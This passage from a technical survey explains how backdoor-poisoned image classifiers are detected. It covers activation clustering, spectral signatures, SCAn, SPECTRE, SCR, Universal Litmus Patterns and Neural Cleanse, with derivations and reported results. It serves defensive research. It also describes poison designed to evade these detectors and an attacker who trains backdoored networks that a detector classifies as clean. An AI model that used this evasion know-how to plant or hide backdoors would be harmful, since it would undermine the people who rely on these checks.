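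Activation clustering worked better with more poison in most cases. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, it removed 85.3% of the blended poison, 95.7% of the input-dependent poison and all of the clean-label poison. It still found none of the ISSBA poison, while SPECTRE removed 99.7% of it. Activation clustering can also fail when about a tenth of a class is poisoned. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it removed none of the poisoned images when Qi and colleagues put a clearly visible patch on 1% of the training images, or roughly 9% of the target class.

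### Why k-means overlooks a small cluster

K-means can miss a group of poisoned samples that is clearly separate from the clean ones, as can be seen in an idealised class. Suppose the activations of the clean samples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. The poisoned samples make up a fraction $p$ of the class, and their activations follow a distribution of the same shape whose centre is a distance $D$ from the clean centre.

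K-means minimises the squared distances from the samples to their cluster means. The total squared distance to the mean of the whole class is fixed, so each split can be judged by how much of that total it accounts for. If k-means separates poisoned from clean samples, the poisoned centre lies $(1-p)D$ from the class mean and the clean centre lies $pD$ from it. Per sample, this split accounts for

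$$p(1-p)^2D^2 + (1-p)p^2D^2 = p(1-p)D^2.$$

K-means could also ignore the poison and cut both clouds in half along the line between their centres. The mean of half a bell curve lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, or about $0.8s$, from the middle, so this cut accounts for $(2/\pi)s^2$ per sample. The poison split beats it only if

$$p(1-p)D^2 > \frac{2}{\pi}s^2.$$

This requires a distance of more than about $2.7s$ at $p = 10\%$, $4.7s$ at $p = 3\%$ (the share in the CIFAR-10 tests), and $8s$ at $p = 1\%$.

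A distance of $4s$ is wide enough that a defender who knew the two centres could draw a line halfway between them and put about 98% of each group on the correct side. But with 3% poison, k-means would still split the clean samples in half, because moving 150 distant points into their own cluster reduces the total squared distance less than dividing 5,000 closer ones.

Real activations don't spread equally in all directions. If the clean samples vary most in one direction, a split across it accounts for more of the total variance, and the poisoned samples must lie even farther away for k-means to separate them. The calculation also leaves out the rescaling done by independent component analysis. Rescaling can give a small difference more weight, but it can also shrink the gap that k-means needs, because it is based on the spread of the whole class, including the poisoned samples.

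Hayase and colleagues observed a similar drop when they ran plain 2-means on CIFAR-10 activations. An oracle picked the right cluster for them, which is help no defender would have, and they removed a random selection from it, 1.5 times as large as the number of poisoned samples. In one clean-label attack, this removed 245 of 250 poisoned images, but only 24 when there were 125 and 5 when there were 62. The random selection makes the drop steeper, since it includes few poisoned images once they share a cluster with thousands of clean ones.

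Removing the wrong images can strengthen a backdoor. In an attack with a single coloured pixel and 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 62.7% without defense and 84.2% after this version of clustering and retraining.

### Other tests on the same activations

Like activation clustering, several later detectors train a network on the suspect data and record its activations for each class. They differ in how they search those activations for poisoned samples.

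*Spectral signatures*, the method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gives each sample an outlier score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For each class, the defender finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most. The score of sample $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is its list of activations and $\bar h$ is the mean of the class. A poisoned group far from the clean one stretches the class along the line between them, so $v$ should point roughly along that line and the poisoned samples should score highest. In the idealised class above, with enough samples, any gap at all would make this the direction of greatest variation, even if k-means preferred another cut.

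The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. The method then removes 1.5 times that number from every class, whether or not it contains poison. With a limit of 150 on CIFAR-10, it removes 225 images from each of the ten classes. At least 2,100 of these 2,250 images are clean.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of each group in any direction. The required distance is therefore about $7.7\sigma$ at 10% poison and $14\sigma$ at 3%. These distances are larger than those in the k-means calculation, but they guarantee separation for groups of almost any shape, and Tran and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. For both k-means and the scores, the required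 distance grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

In practice, the method often worked in conditions well short of those the guarantee requires. Tran and colleagues report 16 main tests on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images. In 14 of them, at most ten poisoned images remained after filtering. In the other two, 24 and 57 remained. After retraining, the backdoor had almost disappeared in every case. They also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, much as Chen and colleagues had merged three digits. The method removed every poisoned car image from that class.

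With 150 poisoned samples, the results were weaker. Qi and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed between 53.8% and 98.0% of the poisoned samples across the six attacks. The share removed did not reliably predict whether the backdoor survived. The method removed about 63% of the poisoned samples in both the ISSBA and source-specific attacks, but after retraining, the ISSBA backdoor worked on 1.1% of triggered images and the source-specific backdoor worked on 96.4%.

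*SCAn*, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Demon in the Variant*, uses the other classes to learn what natural variety looks like. It treats each sample's activations as the sum of an identity, which all members of a class share, and a variation such as lighting or pose:

$$h = \mu_{\text{class}} + \epsilon.$$

SCAn assumes that the variation $\epsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate that distribution from the whole dataset. For each class, it then computes a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed activations are under a single identity and under a mixture of two. An unusually high ratio marks the class as poisoned.

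The defender needs some verified clean data but does not need to know how much of the training set is poisoned. Tang and colleagues tried amounts of clean data from 1% to 10% of the training set. They designed SCAn for tasks such as recognising faces or traffic signs, where every class varies in similar ways. That assumption is less plausible for a dataset that contains both frogs and trucks.

Experiments by Tang and colleagues also complicate the view of Chen and colleagues that poisoned samples separate from clean ones because they keep features of their source class. Tang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign network using 200 poisoned images, all from one class. When the trigger was added to other images, the network assigned 54.6% of images from all classes to the target class, and 98.7% of images that showed no sign. The network had learned to respond to the trigger almost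 regardless of what else was in the image, which suggests that the trigger itself accounts for much of the separation between poisoned and clean samples.

A source-specific backdoor prevents this shortcut, because the network has to use the trigger and the source class together. In Tang and colleagues' plots, the poisoned and clean activations overlapped. But Qi and colleagues found a visible gap between the two when they trained with random flips and crops, and SCAn removed all the source-specific poison in their test.

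*SPECTRE* addresses a weakness of spectral signatures, which score samples along the direction in which a class varies most. That direction may have nothing to do with poison, and Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned samples often differ from clean ones in a direction with little natural variation. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 3% of the class is poisoned and lies 5 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 1.7, far below the 100 in the first direction, so spectral signatures use the first direction and miss the poison.

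SPECTRE first reduces the activations to a smaller number of dimensions. It then estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean samples alone, using a robust estimator designed to tolerate a limited share of bad data. The covariance describes how much the samples spread in each direction, and the method uses it to rescale them:

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu).$$

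In the example, both directions now have a clean variance of 1, and the poison raises the second to 1.7, which makes it stand out. Independent component analysis also rescales, but it uses the spread of all samples, including the poisoned ones, which hides part of the poison's effect. In the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues found none of them without rescaling, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust estimate.

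The final score weighs the directions according to how much they still stand out after rescaling:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rescaled samples, $I$ is the covariance they would have without poison, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All directions count equally when $\alpha = 0$, and only the most prominent one counts when $\alpha$ is very large. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which suits poison that stands out in one direction as well as poison spread over several.

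SPECTRE requires the share of poisoned samples in advance, both to compute the robust estimate and to set how many samples to remove. It does not require the target class, because it selects the class with the highest average score. In the experiments by Hayase and colleagues, this selection was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

SPECTRE's lead on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to every dataset. Qi and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned samples in the blended, input-dependent and source-specific attacks, while activation clustering removed 84.8%, 75.9% and 0% respectively. The poisoned samples were again 0.3% of the training set, but with so many classes this is more than a tenth of the size of an average class, and a larger share is easier for k-means to separate.

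All four methods rely on latent separability. Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data to evade such methods, and it defeated all four on CIFAR-10. The attack's advantage shrank as the number of poisoned samples grew, and with 1,000 the poison was much easier to find.

Qi and colleagues calculated silhouette scores from the true division into poisoned and clean samples. The six ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the two designed ones only 0.11 and 0.09, so the detectors were not simply overlooking a clear gap. The difference that remained showed up only when the true labels were used to look for it. Backdoor training commonly separates poisoned samples from clean ones, but a defender cannot assume that it always will.

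### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use activation clustering as a baseline, and its results range from near-perfect to almost useless. *NCCR* (2025) reports scores of 0.983 to 0.992 on CIFAR-10, using a 34-layer network and four attacks that include BadNets and a blended trigger, and scores above 0.997 on traffic signs. *RPP* (2026) studies training sets with classes of unequal size, and there activation clustering scores between 9.3% and 97.8% across ten settings. Unequal classes are naturally difficult for the method because it judges clusters by their share of a class.

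*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) varied the amount of poison but always used the same trigger, a small white square. Its version of activation clustering used principal component analysis. Like the version in Qi and colleagues, it flagged a cluster only if the cluster held at most 35% of its class. The table shows averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. The AUC measures how well spectral signatures rank poisoned samples above clean ones.

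| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Poison found by activation clustering | AUC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

At the highest poisoning rate, activation clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. The 35% limit on cluster size is probably the reason. If k-means separated the poisoned half of the class from the clean half, both clusters were too large to flag. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated them, but even with a perfect split, the defender would not have known which half to delete.

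Tamang does not explain the decline of spectral signatures, but the score's formula suggests a cause. The poisoned centre lies $(1-p)D$ from the class mean and the clean centre lies $pD$ from it. When half the class is poisoned, these distances are equal, so a score based on squared distance from the mean cannot separate the groups. Both methods therefore have a lower and an upper limit on the amount of poison.

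The same experiments included training sets without poison. On clean CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged no images in three runs, but 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random starting point. On chest X-rays, where poison never exceeded 28% of the target class, it found at least 99.5% of the poison at every poisoning rate and flagged no images when the data was clean.

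Newer papers often use the later detectors for comparison instead of activation clustering. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested nine methods, though not activation clustering, against twelve attacks with an 18-layer network. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found 40% of the poison on average. It found at least 90% in five attacks but failed to identify the poisoned class in the other seven. One of the failures was BadNets with 500 poisoned images, although Qi and colleagues had found that SCAn removed 99.1% of the poisoned images in a BadNets attack with only 150. Published detection rates evidently depend a good deal on the network and the implementation.

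SPECTRE found 86% of the poisoned samples on average, even though Yang and colleagues gave it both the target class and the number of poisoned samples. It found at least 83% in each of the eight attacks that poisoned 1% or 2% of the training set. In the four attacks that poisoned 5%, where poisoned samples made up a third to a half of the target class, it found between 38% and 95%. A robust estimate of the clean samples probably becomes unreliable when so much of the class is poisoned. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, it found about 66% on average.

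The new method, SCR, found 99.7% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on the other two datasets. It needs a small set of trusted images, by default 30 per class. For each training sample, SCR finds the weighted average of trusted activations from the same class that is closest to the sample's own activations, and subtracts it. The remainder is the part that the clean examples don't account for. An unusual clean image may also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for a shift that many samples in a class share, and scores each sample by how far it lies in that direction.

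SCR wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images on average. At that rate, filtering a training set with 500 poisoned images would also remove nearly 1,000 clean ones. Removing the clean images did little harm. After retraining on the remaining images, the average attack success rate was 0.5%, and accuracy on clean test images was 94.6%, compared with 95.0% for a network trained on the original, unpoisoned data.

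## Universal Litmus Patterns: testing a finished image classifier

Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs) test a finished network using only its outputs on a few images, whereas every method in the previous two sections searches a training set.

Kolouri and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a problem of classifying networks. They train hundreds of clean and hundreds of backdoored networks, label each one, and train a detector on them. Classifying networks is harder than classifying images of a fixed size. Networks can differ in depth, in the number of filters and in the functions between layers, so a detector cannot just compare their weights one by one.

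They ignore the weights and describe each network by its logits on a fixed set of images. Any ten-class classifier produces ten logits per image, whatever its design. The method optimises the images, called ULPs, so that clean and backdoored networks produce different logits on them. *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks*, a patent from HRL Laboratories, the research company where Kolouri worked, explains that the patterns are "universal" because they should reveal a backdoor regardless of its trigger.

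### From logits to a verdict

Suppose there are $M$ patterns, $z_1$ to $z_M$, and the networks distinguish $K$ classes. Feeding pattern $z_m$ to a network $f$ gives a list of $K$ logits, $f(z_m)$. The method joins the $M$ lists in order into one vector of $K \times M$ numbers. With ten patterns, the vector has 100 numbers for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 430 for GTSRB, which has 43.

A simple classifier turns this vector into a probability that the network contains a backdoor. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products and an offset $b$ to get a score,

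$$s = b + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \cdot f(z_m), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $w_m$ holds the $K$ weights for pattern $m$ and $p$ is the probability. Kolouri and colleagues use a softmax classifier with two outputs, "clean" and "poisoned", which is equivalent to this formula.

A toy example has two classes, one pattern, both weights equal to 1 and an offset of −4. A clean network with logits of 1 and 2 has a score of −1 and a 27% probability of being backdoored. A backdoored network with logits of 1 and 5 has a score of 2 and a probability of 88%. The detector works if training can find patterns and weights that separate clean and backdoored networks this clearly across the whole population.

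Kolouri and colleagues also tried combining the lists by taking the average or maximum for each class over all patterns. This shortens the vector to $K$ numbers, but the results were equal or worse. They say joining the lists works best with few patterns and might lose its advantage with many.

### What the optimisation minimises

The patterns and the classifier are the solution of a single optimisation problem:

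$$\min_{z,\,w,\,b}\; \big[\mathcal{L}(p_1, c_1) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(p_N, c_N)\big] + \lambda\,\big[R(z_1) + \dots + R(z_M)\big].$$

There are $N$ training networks. For the $n$-th network, $p_n$ is the probability that the classifier computes from its joined logits, and $c_n$ is its label, 0 for clean and 1 for backdoored. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far $p_n$ is from $c_n$. The optimisation can change the patterns $z$ and the classifier's weights $w$ and offset $b$. HRL Laboratories' patent specifies the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a backdoored network and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a clean one. In the toy case, the losses are about 0.13 and 0.31.

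The second sum discourages noisy patterns. Its term $R(z_m) = \lVert\nabla z_m\rVert_1$ is the total variation of the pattern $z_m$, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts relative to correct classification.

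Some such restraint makes sense because the optimisation could easily fit the patterns to accidental features of the training networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so ten patterns contain 30,720 adjustable numbers, while the training population for that dataset had only 800 networks.

Kolouri and colleagues use random dropout for a related purpose. During the optimisation, they switch off randomly chosen units in the training networks, so that each network behaves slightly differently on each pass. People who train image classifiers often rotate or shift their images for the same reason, to stop the classifier from relying on incidental details. Here the training examples are networks, and dropout varies them without the need to train more. The experiments include no run without dropout or without the total-variation term, so how much either contributes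 is unknown.

### How an image becomes a litmus pattern

The optimisation starts with $M$ random images and a random classifier. It feeds the images to the training networks, joins the logits, computes each network's probability and compares it with the label. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss changes with each classifier weight and each pixel, and the optimisation adjusts the weights and pixels to reduce the loss. The training networks' own weights stay fixed. These steps repeat until the images and the classifier converge.

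For the classifier above, the gradient with respect to a pattern is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_m} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (p_n - c_n)\, J_n(z_m)^{\top} w_m + \lambda\, \frac{\partial R(z_m)}{\partial z_m},$$

where $p_n$ is the probability for network $n$, and $J_n(z_m)$ is a table of how much each of its logits changes with each pixel. If a backdoored network has a probability of only 0.3, then $p_n - c_n$ is −0.7. Because the optimisation moves against the gradient, it changes the pixels so as to raise that network's score. For a clean network with the same probability, the factor is 0.3, and the change lowers its score.

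All the networks share the same patterns, so these adjustments add up. Changes that would raise the scores of clean and backdoored networks equally tend to cancel out, leaving those that affect backdoored networks more than clean ones, or in the opposite direction. The calculation uses no natural images, and the finished patterns need not resemble any class.

### The cost of building the test and the cost of using it

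Building the detector takes a lot of computation. Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and network design. The builder also needs full access to these networks, because backpropagation has to pass through their layers to reach the pixels.

To test a suspect network, the user feeds the $M$ patterns through it, concatenates the logits and applies the classifier to them. This takes only $M$ forward passes, with no gradients and no images apart from the patterns. On a single P100 GPU, a test took about 10 milliseconds for a network trained on MNIST, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for GTSRB.

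The user must be able to obtain the logits, so a service that returns only the name of the most likely class is not enough. In the procedure described in HRL Laboratories' patent, the user avoids this problem by uploading the network's design and weights. The patent also suggests displaying a pattern on a phone screen in front of a camera, but the published experiments fed the patterns directly to the networks.

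Kolouri and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no access to the suspect network's training data, which may be secret or lost. Whoever builds the detector still needs data for the same task to train the model population. A user can avoid this work only if a suitable population or a finished set of patterns already exists, so Kolouri and colleagues published hundreds of their networks along with the code.

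The patent proposes reporting the probability $p$ to the user as the detector's confidence, but usually half of the networks in the training population are backdoored. If only one network in a hundred is backdoored in a repository, a $p$ of 90% that is well calibrated for a half-backdoored population corresponds to a real probability of about 8%.

The patent suggests retraining the network on a small set of clean data after an alarm. Wang and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt this remedy. After they fine-tuned four networks with BadNets backdoors for one pass over clean images, the triggers still worked more than 93% of the time in all four.

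### Twenty triggers and thousands of networks

For each dataset, Kolouri and colleagues designed 20 small patches as triggers. The patches measured 7 by 7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and 5 by 5 for the other datasets. They used ten triggers for the networks that trained the detector and the other ten for the networks that tested it, so none of the test triggers were used in training.

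Each backdoored network had one trigger, one source class and one target class. MNIST has 90 possible pairs of different source and target digits, and Kolouri and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks for each pair, plus 900 clean networks in total. They put the trigger in a random corner of the image for MNIST and CIFAR-10, at a random place on the sign for GTSRB, and anywhere in the image for Tiny-ImageNet. For GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the test networks also had source-target pairs that did not occur in the training population.

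The default ratio of poisoned to clean images was 50%. Since an MNIST digit has only about 6,000 training images, this probably refers to the source class rather than the whole training set. The backdoors had average attack success rates between 97.2% and 100%.

The experiments used two common network designs. VGG-like networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers with small filters, while ResNet-like networks add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Except on MNIST, the networks began with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to rotate, shift and scale the image before classification.

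The backdoored networks averaged 99.4% accuracy on clean MNIST digits, but only 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 45.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. Networks that people download are often much more accurate. Yang and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network, for example, reached 95.0%. A detector trained on weaker networks might work less well on stronger ones, but the experiments did not test this.

### Detection results

The table shows the AUC of each detector. The "noise" columns show a control experiment in which Kolouri and colleagues replaced the patterns with random images and trained only the classifier. "Neural Cleanse" is a simplified version of the method by Wang and colleagues.

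| Dataset and network | Noise, 1 image | Noise, 10 images | Neural Cleanse, simplified | ULPs, 1 pattern | ULPs, 5 patterns | ULPs, 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.56 | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
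| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.61 | 0.54 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With five or ten patterns, ULPs beat both alternatives in every comparison Kolouri and colleagues ran. Optimising the images clearly matters on the harder datasets, where random images did little better than guessing. On MNIST, a single random image gave an AUC of 0.94, the same as a single optimised pattern. Backdoored digit classifiers evidently differed from clean ones so broadly that almost any input could reveal the difference, which makes the perfect score on MNIST less impressive than it looks.

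One pattern was often not enough. On GTSRB, a single pattern gave an AUC of 0.55 for ResNet-like networks, no better than noise, while five gave 0.96. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Kolouri and colleagues do not explain these increases. A single image may have too little room for features that reveal many different backdoors, or the optimisation may have got stuck at a poor solution, which would be less likely with more patterns.

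Using ten patterns instead of five made little difference, and on Tiny-ImageNet the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.92. With 200 classes, ten patterns give the classifier 2,000 numbers per network, probably more than the number of networks used to train it, so it may have fit accidental differences between them. The drop could also be chance. For a test with 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, as on GTSRB, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.01. The real uncertainty is larger because the backdoored test networks share only ten triggers and results may vary between optimisation runs.

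A high AUC also does not guarantee good yes-or-no decisions. An earlier version of the paper by Kolouri and colleagues reports that five patterns classified 74.5% of the CIFAR-10 test networks correctly, but its table gives an AUC of 0.99 for five patterns. If both figures describe the same detector, it ranked the networks almost perfectly, but its threshold was wrong for the new triggers. The 74.5% may instead be left over from an older experiment, since it does not appear in the published version. With ten patterns, the earlier version reports 84.6% accuracy on GTSRB's VGG-like networks. The published version reports 95.8% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

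### Neural Cleanse as a point of comparison

Neural Cleanse examines one suspect network at a time and needs no model population. For each class, it searches for the smallest trigger that would make the network assign clean images to that class. The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the original image $x$ the pattern covers:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lvert m\rvert.$$

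Here $\ell$ is low when the network assigns the altered image $x'$ to class $y_t$, and $\lvert m\rvert$, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the trigger. A clean network usually requires a large change before it labels every image as, say, a stop sign. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one class, so that class needs a much smaller trigger than the others.

Wang and colleagues detect this difference with an anomaly index, which is the distance of a class's trigger size from the median size, divided by the typical distance. The typical distance is 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If five classes need triggers of size 12, 90, 95, 100 and 105, the median is 95 and the typical distance is about 7.4. The class with a trigger of size 12 has an index of about 11, far above their threshold of 2. In their main experiments, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and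 all six clean ones scored below 2.

Kolouri and colleagues used a modified version of this procedure for comparison. It searches for a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, which suits their backdoors because each has a single source class. It also drops the penalty on the mask and assumes that the defender knows the trigger's size. The network's score is the loss of the most successful pair, so a network looks suspicious if a patch of the known size can easily make it mistake one class for another.

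This removes the comparison of trigger sizes within a network, which is the basis of the original method. A clean network may have two classes, such as two speed limits, that are so similar that a small patch can turn one into the other. The simplified version uses only the easiest pair, so it could mistake this natural similarity for a backdoor. The original would compare that pair with all the others in the network. Wang and colleagues had proposed their own version for backdoors with a single source class. It keeps the size comparison and detected one such backdoor on MNIST.

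The AUCs of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on GTSRB therefore do not show how well the original Neural Cleanse would have done. It might have done better because it compares trigger sizes, or worse because it is not given the trigger's size in advance. ULPs are also trained on hundreds of labelled networks with triggers similar to those in the test, while Neural Cleanse uses clean images and the suspect network. When Neural Cleanse succeeds, it also identifies the target class and reconstructs a working trigger, which a ULP score does not do.

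The speed comparison has similar limits. On GTSRB, the simplified Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes per network, about 90,000 times as long as the 20 milliseconds ULPs took. Neural Cleanse took about 4 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 3 on MNIST. Kolouri and colleagues did not run it on Tiny-ImageNet because it required too much computation.

Most of the 30 minutes is spent testing all 1,806 ordered pairs of GTSRB's 43 classes. The original method runs one search per class, and Wang and colleagues suggest ways to shorten both versions. On a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, stopping unpromising searches early reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours. But even if the GTSRB search were 100 times faster, it would take 18 seconds, so ULPs would still be far quicker to use.

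The ratio leaves out the time needed to build the detector. If training one network took ten minutes, training 2,000 would take 20,000 minutes, as long as the simplified Neural Cleanse would need to test 667 GTSRB networks. ULPs therefore suit a repository that checks many similar networks much better than a user who wants to check one.

### Other architectures, trigger sizes and amounts of poison

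The main tests used the same network design for training and testing. To test whether the patterns work on other designs, Kolouri and colleagues trained 600 VGG-like networks on GTSRB with random depths, numbers of filters and fully connected layer sizes. They also trained 400 ResNet-like networks with random depths and numbers of filters. Half of the networks in each group were backdoored. Ten patterns optimised on one fixed design still detected backdoors in the random networks of the same family.

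Results were weaker when the patterns came from one family and the suspect network from the other. Kolouri and colleagues describe this as some loss of sensitivity in the paper and as limited transferability between VGG and ResNet on their project page. They recommend building the detector with the same type of architecture as the networks it will test. A repository with many kinds of network would therefore need several populations, or a mixed one.

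Changing the size of the trigger also reduced performance. Five patterns optimised on networks with 7-by-7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5-by-5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. In the main GTSRB tests, five patterns had reached 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the network design. *HaS-Nets* (2020) criticises the method for presupposing the trigger size. Kolouri and colleagues' results support a milder version of this criticism, since detection got worse but remained well above chance. However, they compared only two similar sizes, and a patch covering a quarter of the sign would be a much harder test.

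Another experiment lowered the poisoning ratio for the MNIST networks from 50% to 25%, 12%, 5% and 1%. If the ratio refers to the source class, 1% is only about 60 images. With five patterns, ULPs stayed above 95% at every ratio, while five random images fell to almost 60% at the lowest. (Kolouri and colleagues call these figures accuracies in the text, but their graph shows the AUC.) A heavily poisoned digit classifier may differ from a clean one on almost any input, but at low ratios the difference is more specific, and only the optimised patterns detected it reliably. The experiment covered only digits, so it is unclear whether the same holds for photographs or road signs.

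### Why the patterns might work

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that the patterns work because each one becomes a collection of many trigger-like features during optimisation. A convolutional network recognises objects by combinations of features, and responds to a feature in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. A backdoored network has learned to treat its trigger as an important feature of the target class. When it receives a pattern, one of the pattern's features is likely to resemble the trigger and raise the logit of the target class.

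Any class could be the target, so for this to work, the linear classifier must treat a raised logit for any class as evidence of a backdoor. It could do this by giving positive weights to the logits of many classes, as in the toy example above. Different patterns could also be suited to detecting different target classes, which would help explain why five patterns do so much better than one.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The detector recognised triggers it had not seen in training, as it should if the patterns contain many different small shapes. It also worked when the trigger appeared at random places on a road sign, which agrees with the claim about location. The results with random images show that a busy picture alone is not enough on the harder datasets.

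Trigger-like shapes in a pattern could be enough to activate these backdoors, even though the backdoors should respond only to a trigger on an image of the source class, which a pattern need not contain. The trigger for the traffic-sign backdoor of Tang and colleagues worked even on images that showed no sign, and the networks of Kolouri and colleagues may have learned a similar shortcut.

Kolouri and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They did not remove parts of a pattern to see which ones mattered, measure how closely the patterns resembled the triggers, or check whether the target class's logit was the one that rose. The success of random noise on MNIST suggests that a backdoor can also change a network's outputs in ways that have little to do with the trigger's shape. The patterns may exploit both these changes and those related to the trigger's shape.

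### What the detector assumes

Whoever builds the detector has to know the task and its classes. A detector for CIFAR-10 takes ten logits per pattern in a particular order, so it cannot test a 43-class traffic-sign network, and its results would be unreliable for a ten-class network that listed its classes in a different order. Someone who replaces a network's final layer to recognise new objects would also need a new detector.

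The model population has to resemble the networks under test. In the experiments, the same team trained both groups on the same dataset and, except in the tests on random architectures, with the same network design. An outside company might use other images of the same signs or train for longer, and these differences could shift a clean network's logits enough to cause a false alarm. The experiments do not separate these effects from the effect of a backdoor.

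All the triggers were small patches, and every backdoor linked one source class to one target class. The new triggers used to test the detector were other patches from the same set of 20 designs. Kolouri and colleagues did not test faint patterns spread over the whole image, triggers that change from image to image, or backdoors that send every class to the target. A defender could add examples of such attacks to the population, but only if the defender had thought of them.

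The detector also depends on the attacker being unable to train against it. An attacker with full access to the patterns and classifier defeated it by training backdoored networks that it classified as clean. Kolouri and colleagues reply that the outputs of these networks still differed from those of both clean and ordinary backdoored networks, so a more complex classifier might recognise them.

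## Detectors of backdoored image models after Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri and colleagues trained all the networks they used to build and test their detector. In *Odyssey* (2020), Edraki, Karim and colleagues ran ULPs on networks from other sources as well. They also ran Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a closely related method by Xu and colleagues that, like ULPs, learns both its inputs and its classifier from clean and backdoored example networks.

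For these tests, Edraki and colleagues built Odysseus, a collection of 3,460 classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, roughly half of them clean. The CIFAR-10 networks use four designs. The triggers include 47 small patterns, placed at random positions, and colour filters that change the whole image. Some backdoors send every class to one target, some give each class its own target, and others mix the two. Each of Kolouri and colleagues' backdoors had a single source class and a single target class.

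The table shows the percentage of networks that each method classified correctly. TrojAI is a US government research programme that published its own collections of clean and backdoored networks.

| Networks under test | ULPs | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Edraki and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, from Kolouri and colleagues | 96.5 | 53.4 | 67.6 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, from Odysseus | 68.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
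| CIFAR-10, new colour-filter triggers | 62.9 | 61.4 | not run | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, networks trained with added noise | 60.9 | 71.9 | not run | 84.6 |
| TrojAI Round 0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 83.4 |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 57.1 | 73.0 |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 53.4 | 46.6 | not run | 61.1 |

The first row confirms the original result, since Kolouri and colleagues had reported 95.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. On every other collection, ULPs did much worse.

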